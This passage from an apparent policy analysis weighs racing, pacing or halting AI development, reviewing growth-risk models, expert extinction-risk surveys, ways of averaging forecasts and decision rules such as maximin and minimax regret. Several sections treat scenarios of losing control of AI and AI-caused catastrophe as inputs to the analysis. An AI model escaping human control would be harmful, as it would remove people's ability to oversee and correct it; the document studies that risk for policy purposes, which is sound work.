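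In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the best-developed argument against waiting. They begin with a model in which the risk of catastrophe in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If it does fall towards zero, faster progress gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner. They point out that returning the world to its 1924 state might reduce the risk at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, which is another reason to hurry.

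Their conclusions about step risk are weaker. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk no matter how many run at once, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only giving up the advanced ones would reduce it. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

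The business newsletter 2PM took this to mean that speeding up is almost always safer than waiting. But according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if each extra experiment adds more danger when many are already under way. A growth rate can also be well above zero but lower than the present one.

For AI, the bigger limitation is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest result assumes all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while protective tools and policies improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. People in the caution frame fear something similar, that AI capabilities are accelerating while alignment research and legislation are not.

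So a great deal depends on how much protection safety research produces per month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works this out for a single AI developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The starting assumptions come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of losing control.

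Gan then imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling of roughly 1% and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. Without further safety research, the most capable model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling by the end, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If all of the developer's computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

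The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. In practice, the research must be somewhat more productive than that, because development also uses computing power.

Under Gan's main policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the normal development path after a delay. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so development then needs a smaller share of it, and the developer can put the rest into more safety research. At the lowest safety research productivity for which this works, the risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the 75% is one group's judgement, so the calculation is better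 evidence about what a regulator would need to find out than about how well a slowdown would work.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing capabilities also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next arrives. They add that treaties, laws and public debate take time however good the models are. If both sides are partly right, a pause could do more good once models are useful for safety research than years earlier. But Gan notes that a late pause can't undo risks already taken.

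Forecasters mostly think the speed of AI progress affects the risk of catastrophe. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress.

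### Turning the cruxes into a choice

The invented example of a government that can race, pace or halt shows how beliefs about these cruxes lead to a policy. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Policy | Alignment is hard | A rival's lead is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 100 |
| Pace | 30 | 80 |
| Halt | 50 | 40 |

Suppose for now that exactly one of these situations is real. Call the probability that alignment is hard *p*, so the probability that a rival's lead is dangerous is 1 − *p*. The expected score of a policy is its score in each situation multiplied by the probability of that situation, added together:

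- Race: 0 × *p* + 100 × (1 − *p*) = 100 − 100*p*
- Pace: 30 × *p* + 80 × (1 − *p*) = 80 − 50*p*
- Halt: 50 × *p* + 40 × (1 − *p*) = 40 + 10*p*

Race and Pace have the same expected score when 100 − 100*p* = 80 − 50*p*, which gives *p* = 0.40. Pace and Halt are equal when 80 − 50*p* = 40 + 10*p*, which gives *p* = 0.67. These are *threshold probabilities*, the points at which the best policy changes. The government should race if *p* is below 0.40, pace if it is between 0.40 and 0.67, and halt if it is above 0.67.

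Each threshold depends only on what the government would gain and lose by switching policies. If it switches from Race to Pace, it loses 20 points if a rival's lead is dangerous and gains 30 if alignment is hard. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.40. Switching from Pace to Halt loses 40 points in the first case and gains 20 in the second, so the government should be more confident that alignment is hard before switching to Halt.

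The two-column table leaves out two important possibilities, that alignment is hard and a rival's lead is also dangerous, and that neither is true. A four-column table covers all the combinations.

| Policy | Only alignment is hard | Only a rival's lead is dangerous | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Pace | 30 | 80 | 25 | 85 |
| Halt | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 |

Halting does badly when both dangers are real, because a rival carries on and may build a system that nobody can control. When neither is real, racing brings the benefits of AI soonest, but pacing scores only 5 points lower.

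The government now needs a second probability, *q*, that a rival's lead is dangerous. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and independent, each column has a probability of 25%. Racing then scores 47.5 on average, pacing 55 and halting 40. Changing *q* moves the thresholds for *p*:

| Probability that a rival's lead is dangerous (*q*) | Race if *p* is | Pace if *p* is | Halt if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.56 | above 0.56 |
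| 0.5 | below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
| 1 | below 0.44 | above 0.44 | never |

Being sure that alignment is hard is no longer enough to justify halting, because even at *p* = 1, pacing is better than halting once *q* rises above about 0.57. Someone who is sure therefore still has a reason to care how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. They could also rightly object that the table has no option in which the rival halts too.

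Treating the two dangers as independent is convenient but questionable. AI that could give one country lasting dominance would have to be extremely capable, and extremely capable AI may be harder to control. If so, the probability in the "both" column should be higher than *p* multiplied by *q*.

### What experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures. About a quarter of respondents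 said 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% for the same question in the previous survey, which covered 2,778 researchers.

FRI's experts gave lower figures in 2026, though for a different event and with deadlines. Their median probability that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for the same dates were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to Insider.gr.

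People who volunteer their views in public often give higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in an interview series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and that those who agreed mostly had something to say. Amadori and colleagues collected published estimates ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades).

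Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most, and the altered wording may also have raised their answers.

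Wording also changes researchers' answers, sometimes by decades. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. These questions sound almost the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

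Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its methods and attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings, including ones caused by its own brief descriptions of earlier surveys.

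A low response rate could bias the results in either direction. Worried researchers may be more willing to reply, but Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This finding is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about disinformation from day to day.

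The surveys asked about catastrophe, whereas *p* in the worked example is the probability that alignment is hard. The 10% median therefore doesn't show that the government should race, because alignment could be hard without causing a catastrophe, for instance if developers notice in time and stop. If catastrophe happened only when alignment is hard, and then only a quarter of the time, a 10% chance of catastrophe would make *p* 0.40, the point where Race and Pace are equal. The survey's mean of 18% would make *p* 0.72, high enough that the government should halt.

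The answers also depend on what respondents expect governments to do. Someone who expects a successful slowdown may give a low probability of catastrophe, and a government would be misreading that number if it took it as a reason to race. FRI's question about rapid progress is more useful because it is about what would happen under a particular condition. A government choosing between policies would learn even more by asking experts for a separate probability under each policy.

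### How to average experts who disagree

Suppose the government does ask the right question, and one expert thinks there is a 95% chance that alignment is hard while another thinks there is a 2% chance. The ordinary average is 48.5%, so the government should pace.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the experts' *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The first expert's odds are 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. The second's are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. Their product is about 0.388, and its square root, the geometric mean, is about 0.623. Converted back into a probability, this is 0.623 / 1.623, or about 0.38. That is below 0.40, so the government should race. The recommendation has changed even though the experts' opinions and the scores have not, and neither expert gave a probability near the threshold.

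The geometric mean is lower because the second expert, at 49 to 1 against, is more confident than the first, at 19 to 1 in favour. The ordinary average hardly responds to such confidence. If the second expert's estimate fell from 2% to 0.1%, the ordinary average would drop only from 0.485 to about 0.48, but the geometric mean would drop from 0.38 to 0.12.

The ordinary average makes sense if the government thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean is more consistent when new evidence changes both experts' odds by the same factor. If the evidence doubles their odds that alignment is hard, the government gets a geometric mean of 0.55 whether it averages before or after the experts update. The ordinary average is 0.65 if the government averages first and 0.51 if it averages afterwards, and the two differ unless it also changes how much it trusts each expert.

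But the geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme views. For Amadori and colleagues' list, it would be exactly 0%, because it multiplies the odds together and LeCun's are zero. The ordinary average of the same six estimates is about 49%, counting Amodei's range of 10 to 25% as 17.5% and Yudkowsky's estimate as 95%.

A government can calculate both averages and check whether its choice changes. If it does, the government can use the scores to see how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. Racing scores less than one point higher than pacing at *p* = 0.38, but about four points lower at 0.485. If the government can't decide which average to trust, it has more to lose by racing.

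It would be better to ask the experts why they disagree before averaging their estimates. They may mean different things by "hard", or one may be assuming a slower schedule. A short conversation might clear up that kind of misunderstanding, whereas an average hides it.

### How counting frames changes the weights

A planner who distrusts all expert estimates may give every frame the same weight, but the result then depends on how many frames are on the list. With one caution frame and one competition frame, each gets a weight of 50%. Racing scores 50 on average, pacing 55 and halting 45, so the government chooses pacing.

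Now suppose someone divides the competition frame into "military competition" and "commercial competition", with the same scores for both. Caution gets a third of the weight, and the two competition frames get two thirds between them. Racing now scores 66.7, pacing 63.3 and halting 43.3, so the government races even though it has learned nothing new about AI or its rivals.

Splitting caution has the opposite effect. With three identical caution frames and one competition frame, caution has 75% of the weight, and the government should halt. An adviser could get a preferred result by adding categories, and other advisers might think the list had just become more detailed.

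Published lists have this problem even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. A planner who gave each of Maas's fifteen perspectives equal weight would give *Containing* about 7%, and that figure would be slightly higher if Maas had merged two of the others. Two of Amadori and colleagues' three doctrines, dominance and replacement, split much of the competition frame between them, so equal weights would favour competition.

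The effect is smaller when the new frames are really different. Suppose the government treats the extinction doctrine as "only alignment is hard", the dominance doctrine as "only a rival's lead is dangerous" and the replacement doctrine as "neither". If each gets a third of the weight, racing scores 63.3 and pacing 65. Pacing stays ahead because it loses little when neither danger is real.

Planners can avoid the simplest version of the problem by assigning probabilities to claims about the world before they divide anything into frames. If there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, splitting the competition frame in two should leave 50% for caution and 25% for each kind of competition. Someone still has to choose the claims and justify the 50%, which equal weighting had seemed to make unnecessary.

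### Whether these probabilities mean anything

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of such numbers for policy. They argue that a probability needs a basis, such as an insurer's long records or a precise model. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither, so they can offer only personal judgements, which differ wildly.

They apply this to their own forecast too. They call it the median outcome but don't put probabilities on it. They prefer to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. But calling an outcome the median is a rough claim about probability, so they still make some judgements of this kind.

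Some people who give numbers accept part of the criticism. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. The two remarks are consistent if the 10% means that he wouldn't be surprised if it happened but wouldn't bet on it. It would be a mistake to treat his 10% as clearly different from someone else's 15%.

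The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that planners rarely need an exact probability. In the two-column example, a government needs to know only whether *p* is below 0.40, above 0.67 or in between. If it is unsure whether *p* is 0.45 or 0.60, it can still choose to pace. A government that accepts the scores and decides to race is acting as if *p* were below 0.40, even if it refuses to give a number.

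Some thresholds are so low that a wide range of experts would put *p* above them. Suppose a safety measure lowers the government's payoff by 1 point in every situation but adds 60 if alignment is hard. The measure is worthwhile if *p* is above 1/60, or about 0.017, so even the expert who said 2% should support it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety.

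This reply has a serious weakness, because the thresholds come from scores, which are also judgements. If pacing scored 20 instead of 30 when alignment is hard, the government should race when *p* is below 0.50 and pace only when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.57. If it scored 10, pacing would never be the best policy. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the threshold is no better founded than the probability.

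But asking about thresholds makes some disagreements easier to discuss. Planners need only compare what they would gain and lose by moving from one policy to the next, without agreeing on how good or bad each future is on a scale of 0 to 100. They can also test whether a reasonable change in those gains and losses would alter their choice.

The range of expert opinion is a harder problem. Estimates of the danger from misalignment run from under 5% to over 95%, so they fall on both sides of every threshold in the two-column table. The reply therefore works well for precautions that require little sacrifice and that nearly everyone would support, but much less well for the choice between racing, pacing and halting. A government that can only place *p* between 0.2 and 0.6 still doesn't know whether to race or pace. It needs either better evidence about alignment or a decision rule that doesn't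 depend on a single probability.

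## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unreliable

If *p*, the probability that alignment is hard, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, taking the midpoint of 0.40 doesn't help the government in the invented example choose between racing and pacing, because both have the same expected score there. Decision theorists have proposed several other rules for such cases. Some need a single probability, some only a range, and some no probabilities.

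Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the choice into two steps. The decision maker first drops every *dominated* option, one that some other option at least matches in every situation and beats in at least one. Suppose the government could also announce a slowdown and not enforce it, which would score 20 if alignment is hard and 60 if a rival's lead is dangerous. It can drop that option, because Pace scores 30 and 80. Nearly all theorists accept this step. They disagree about the second step, choosing among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski don't consider any of the leading rules more intelligent than the others.

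Race (0 and 100), Pace (30 and 80) and Halt (50 and 40) all survive the first step, so the government needs a rule.

### Expected value and the likeliest frame

*Expected value* is the rule that produces the thresholds of 0.40 and 0.67. The government weights each option's scores by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest total.

Maximising expected welfare means considering both how likely a danger is and how much is at stake, so it can lead to great caution. In the model from *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who follows this rule would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks of extinction.

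But if the probability is unreliable, so is the answer. An insurer with thousands of policies can rely on expected value because gains and losses average out over many decisions. A government may decide only once how fast to build advanced AI, so this common defence of expected value may not apply.

Some planners *act on the most likely frame* instead of calculating expected scores. They choose the best option for the most probable situation and ignore the rest. Under this rule, the government halts if *p* is above 0.5 and races if it is below. It never paces, although pacing has the highest expected score whenever *p* is between 0.40 and 0.67. A change in *p* from 0.49 to 0.51 would switch it from racing to halting.

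Acting on the most likely situation gives staff a clear plan, and it loses little when one frame is almost certainly right. But planners who follow this rule would ignore a 10% chance of extinction. The result also depends on how they list the situations. If *p*, the probability of hard alignment, is 0.45, the government races. If planners then split the other 0.55 into a military danger (0.30) and a commercial one (0.25), hard alignment becomes the most likely situation and the government halts.

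### Maximin, or the best worst case

*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in 1950. The government finds each option's lowest score and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest:

Maximin value = the lowest score across all situations

The lowest score is 0 for Race, 30 for Pace and 40 for Halt, so the government halts. It doesn't need exact scores if it can rank the outcomes. Here it only has to believe that halting while a rival's lead is dangerous (40) is better than pacing when alignment is hard (30), and that racing when alignment is hard (0) is worse than either.

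Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that when a technology such as AI carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case without waiting for the risk to be quantified. He was responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, and he supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that under international law, scientific disagreement about AI's threat to humanity could in theory call for precaution.

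Tokson doesn't rely on maximin alone, though. To show that the risk is meaningful, he cites experts' probability estimates, and he suggests that people can estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Anyone with such numbers, however rough, has more information than maximin uses. Maximin could also justify much more than he asked for. In the invented example, it leads to a halt, whereas SB 1047 mainly required safety testing.

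The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited only special circumstances. In *'We simply do not know'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists Rawls's three conditions:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Racing probably meets the last condition because it could score 0, but pacing may not, since its lowest score is only 10 points below Halt's. A government that would much rather score 80 than 40 also cares a good deal about gains above the minimum. So Rawls's conditions support using maximin to argue against racing, but hardly support using it to argue for halting instead of pacing. Sunstein raises a similar objection about real policy, where eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary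 gains in wealth, health and safety.

Maximin also depends heavily on which situations the government lists. Suppose the government adds a column for the case where both dangers are real, and Race scores 0, Pace 25 and Halt 10. Those are now each policy's lowest scores, so the government switches from halting to pacing. Responding to an overlooked danger is reasonable, but under maximin the government would switch even if the chance that both dangers are real were one in a million.

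The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied Rawls's conditions to climate change, tries to prevent this by counting only credible threats. Deciding which threats are credible still requires a rough judgement of probability.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) found another way to limit the problem. If scores in some bad situation are always lower than in every other situation, a planner can ignore that situation without breaking the requirements that otherwise single out maximin. This might apply to a world where AI destroys civilisation whatever the government does. It doesn't apply to the "both" column, because its scores overlap with those in other columns.

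### Hurwicz's mix of best and worst

Planners who find maximin too gloomy can give some weight to the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel Prize, proposed this in a series of short notes in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The planner picks a degree of optimism, *a*, between 0 and 1:

Hurwicz value = *a* × (highest score) + (1 − *a*) × (lowest score)

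For the three policies, this gives:

- Race: 100*a*
- Pace: 80*a* + 30 × (1 − *a*) = 30 + 50*a*
- Halt: 50*a* + 40 × (1 − *a*) = 40 + 10*a*

The government halts if its optimism is below 0.25, paces if it is between 0.25 and 0.60, and races if it is above 0.60. At zero optimism the rule is the same as maximin.

Because the middle range is wide, a government unsure of its own optimism might still know which policy to choose. But optimism here is an attitude, so no evidence can show that 0.3 is more accurate than 0.7, and two officials who agree about every fact could still choose opposite policies.

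The rule also ignores every score between the best and the worst. Suppose one policy scores 100 in nine of ten situations and 0 in the tenth, while another scores 100 in one and 0 in the other nine. Their best and worst scores are the same, so they tie at every level of optimism. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) fixes this by sorting a policy's scores from lowest to highest and giving each position its own weight. With some weight on the middle positions, the policy that usually does well wins. But the planner then has to justify ten weights and still has no evidence for them.

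### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage criticised maximin's pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book and suggested looking at *regret* instead. Regret is how much worse an option does in a situation than the best option for that situation. The government finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

Regret = (best available score in the situation) − (the option's score)

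If alignment is hard, the best score is Halt's 50. If a rival's lead is dangerous, it is Race's 100.

| Policy | Regret if alignment is hard | Regret if a rival's lead is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Pace | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The government paces, so it can't end up more than 20 points below the best score it could have had. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that this rule and maximin, which people sometimes confuse, lead to the same choice only in special cases. For example, they agree when the best available score is the same in every situation, because a lower score then always means higher regret.

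*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. An opposition party would ask why the government hadn't chosen the policy that turned out best. It is less clear whether a government should care more about this criticism than about the outcome itself.

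The rule's best-known fault is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a proposed treaty scores 95 if alignment is hard, because rivals would then have a strong reason to comply, but only 10 if a rival's lead is dangerous, because the rival would cheat. The best score when alignment is hard is now 95, which increases the regret of every other option in that case.

| Policy | Regret if alignment is hard | Regret if a rival's lead is dangerous | Largest regret |
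|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Pace | 65 | 20 | 65 |
| Halt | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Treaty | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The government now halts instead of pacing, even though it has rejected the treaty and halting is no better or safer than before. An official who wanted a halt could get one by proposing a treaty that had no chance of adoption.

Measuring regret as a fraction of the best score, as some analysts do, wouldn't prevent this. Pace's largest regret would be 65/95, or about 68%, and Halt's would be 60%.

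Climate modellers have a partial answer. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares emissions policies across different model structures and chooses the policy whose largest regret under any model is smallest. It measures regret against the optimal policy for each model, so adding a mediocre policy to the list wouldn't change the benchmark. Nobody can calculate the optimal AI policy for a world where alignment is hard, but a government could still agree on its benchmarks before anyone proposes options, and exclude options it couldn't realistically carry out.

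### Rules for a range of probabilities

Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret discard whatever the government knows about probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough*, distinguish these rules for complete ignorance from rules for people who can name a set of plausible probabilities. A government that has narrowed *p* to between 0.3 and 0.6 can use a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*. It calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range, keeps the lowest and chooses the option for which that is highest:

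Value = the lowest expected value for any *p* in the range

Race and Pace do worst when *p* is 0.6, and Halt does worst when *p* is 0.3:

- Race: 100 − 100 × 0.6 = 40
- Pace: 80 − 50 × 0.6 = 50
- Halt: 40 + 10 × 0.3 = 43

The government paces. The wider range of 0.2 to 0.6 only lowers Halt's figure to 42, so the government that couldn't choose between racing and pacing at the start would also pace.

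With a single probability, this rule is the same as expected value. With a range from 0 to 1, it is the same as maximin. With a range between these extremes, a planner can show how much evidence would change the decision. If the bottom of the range is 0.3, the top would have to rise above 0.74 before the government halted. This also gives advisers a reason to manipulate the range, since one who wants a halt only has to persuade colleagues that they can't rule out 0.8.

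Planners can add some optimism here too, by mixing the best and worst expected results over a set of distributions. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses a rule of this kind. With the range from 0.3 to 0.6, the government would race only if it put a weight above about 0.67 on the best expected result.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that such a planner's choices can't show how uncertain the planner is, because the weight on the worst case and the set of probabilities can't be identified separately. A government that puts all its weight on the worst case and has a probability range of 0.4 to 0.6 scores Race at 40, Pace at 50 and Halt at 44. A government with a wider range of 0.2 to 0.8 that puts one third of its weight on the best case gets the same three scores. Critics who see only the decision to pace can't tell whether to dispute the government's evidence or its attitude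 to uncertainty.

The *domain criterion*, which Mogensen and Thorstad trace to Martin Starr's work in the 1960s, chooses the option that has the highest expected value over the largest part of the range of possible probabilities. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, Race is best over 40% of the range, Halt over 33% and Pace over 27%, so the government races. If *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6, Pace is best over two thirds of the range, so the government paces. The rule ignores how much better one option is than another. It also treats every probability in the range as equally likely, which is a strong assumption for a planner who claims not to know which is correct.

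### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule depends entirely on the ends of the range. If one respected expert says 0.6 and twenty say 0.3, the twenty have no more influence than one would. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a gentler rule in 2005, in *A smooth model of decision making under ambiguity*. The planner calculates an option's expected value under each estimate, adjusts the results so that bad ones count for more, and takes a weighted average:

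Value = μ₁ × φ(E₁) + μ₂ × φ(E₂) + …

E₁ is the option's expected value under the first estimate, and μ₁ is how much the planner trusts that estimate. The function φ adjusts for the planner's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the planner doesn't mind ambiguity and the rule gives the same ranking as expected value. If φ flattens out at higher values, as a logarithm does, an extra point is worth more when the expected value is low, which makes the planner averse to ambiguity. As that aversion grows without limit, the rule approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains.

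Suppose the government trusts two estimates of *p* equally, 0.1 and 0.6. Racing has an expected score of 90 under the lower estimate and 40 under the higher one. Pacing has 75 and 50. The plain averages are 65 for racing and 62.5 for pacing, so a government that doesn't mind ambiguity would race. If φ is the logarithm, the government compares geometric means instead, which are 60 for racing and 61.2 for pacing, so it would pace. If φ is the square root, which is milder, it would still race.

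The smooth ambiguity model separates beliefs about which estimate is right from the attitude towards not knowing, as *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) describes, so planners can debate the two separately. But they must choose a weight for every estimate and a function φ to represent the attitude, which takes more judgement than most other rules require. The shape of φ matters most when the stakes are high. In examples from *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025), the rule departs substantially from expected value only in large-stakes choices.

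### Why no rule has every attractive property

The mathematician John Milnor showed why nobody has fixed the faults in all of these rules, even though each fault looks fixable. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), he studied which requirements, or axioms, each decision rule satisfies. Economists usually cite the version published in 1954.

He assumed that a rule should rank all the options, should prefer an option that is better in every situation, and should not depend on the order or names of the situations. Three of his further axioms matter most for choosing between frames:

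- Splitting one situation into two identical ones shouldn't change the ranking. As Maskin (1979) observes, people can describe the same world with many different lists of situations.
- Adding an option shouldn't change how the existing options rank against each other.
- Adding the same number of points to every option in one situation shouldn't change the ranking. Such a bonus arrives whatever the government does, so it gives no reason to prefer one policy.

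The example shows what happens when the government splits "a rival's lead is dangerous" into two identical situations, adds the treaty, or adds 20 points to every policy's score if alignment is hard. Bold entries show where the policy changes.

| Rule | Original choice | After splitting | After adding the treaty | After adding 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Pace | **Race** | Pace | Pace |
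| Maximin | Halt | Halt | Halt | **Pace** |
| Hurwicz, optimism 0.2 | Halt | Halt | Halt | **Pace** |
| Minimax regret | Pace | Pace | **Halt** | Pace |

No rule that meets Milnor's basic assumptions can pass all three tests. Suppose a rule passes the tests for adding options and adding points, and we use it to compare Race with an invented policy that scores 25 and 75. Subtracting 75 from both policies' scores in the second situation leaves Race with 0 and 25 and the invented policy with 25 and 0. These are the same two scores in reverse order, so a rule that ignores the names of situations must rank the two policies equally. Pace, at 30 and 80, beats the invented policy in both situations, so the rule must rank Pace above Race.

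The same steps work for any two options, and the rule always ranks the one with the higher total first. The rule therefore gives every situation equal weight, and equal weights fail the splitting test.

The choice of rule therefore depends on which fault a government can better tolerate. It should avoid equal weights if its advisers keep redrawing the list of frames, and be careful with minimax regret if they keep proposing unrealistic options.

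### The Bayesian reply

*Bayesians*, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, have a simpler solution, which is to use expected value. It passes all three tests if the probabilities reflect what the planner believes. Splitting a situation then splits its probability too. Milnor's result doesn't apply to Bayesians because they reject his assumption that the names of situations don't matter. If hard alignment is more likely than a dangerous rival, they see no reason to treat the two alike.

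They also argue that consistent choice requires probabilities. Savage, who had suggested minimax regret in 1951, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions chooses as if they assigned a single probability to every event and maximised expected value on some scale. One condition is that a situation in which two options give the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them.

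Someone who breaks these conditions can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose a government thinks *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6 and uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The science ministry considers a programme that costs 45 points and brings 100 if alignment is hard. Its lowest expected benefit is 30, so the ministry rejects it. The defence ministry considers a programme that also costs 45 but brings 100 if a rival's lead is dangerous. Its lowest expected benefit is 40, so it is rejected too. Exactly one of the two situations is real in the simple example, so funding both programmes would have cost 90 and brought 100 for certain.

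A Bayesian would never turn down both, because at any single probability at least one programme is worth 50 or more. A cabinet could avoid the loss without becoming Bayesian by considering the two programmes together, since the package has no ambiguity. But governments often make such decisions in different ministries and different years.

Defenders of the other rules answer that consistency isn't the only thing that matters. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because anyone who thinks it is below 50% should prefer to bet on black there. Many keep their preference after someone explains the inconsistency.

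Dominitz and Manski object on more practical grounds that researchers often have no credible basis for the probability distributions they put on things they know little about. Manski calls the result "incredible certitude". When people hold opposing beliefs of this kind, he calls it "dueling certitudes", a term that fits parts of the AI debate fairly well.

Savage's theorem doesn't specify which probability to use. A government could be consistent with *p* at 0.01 or at 0.99, and it would race in one case and halt in the other. The Bayesian argument is a good reason to coordinate decisions across ministries and to check what probability a policy implies, but it doesn't help much with finding *p*.

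### Economic models of AI regulation

Since 2024, economists have used worst-case reasoning to design AI rules, but mostly for uncertainties narrower than which frame is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about its technology, or how fast. They look for the policy with the best worst case across every way the developer might learn. That policy resembles a regulatory sandbox, a protected space for trying out new products. The developer pays a fixed fee and can then develop the technology untaxed, up to a hard quota.

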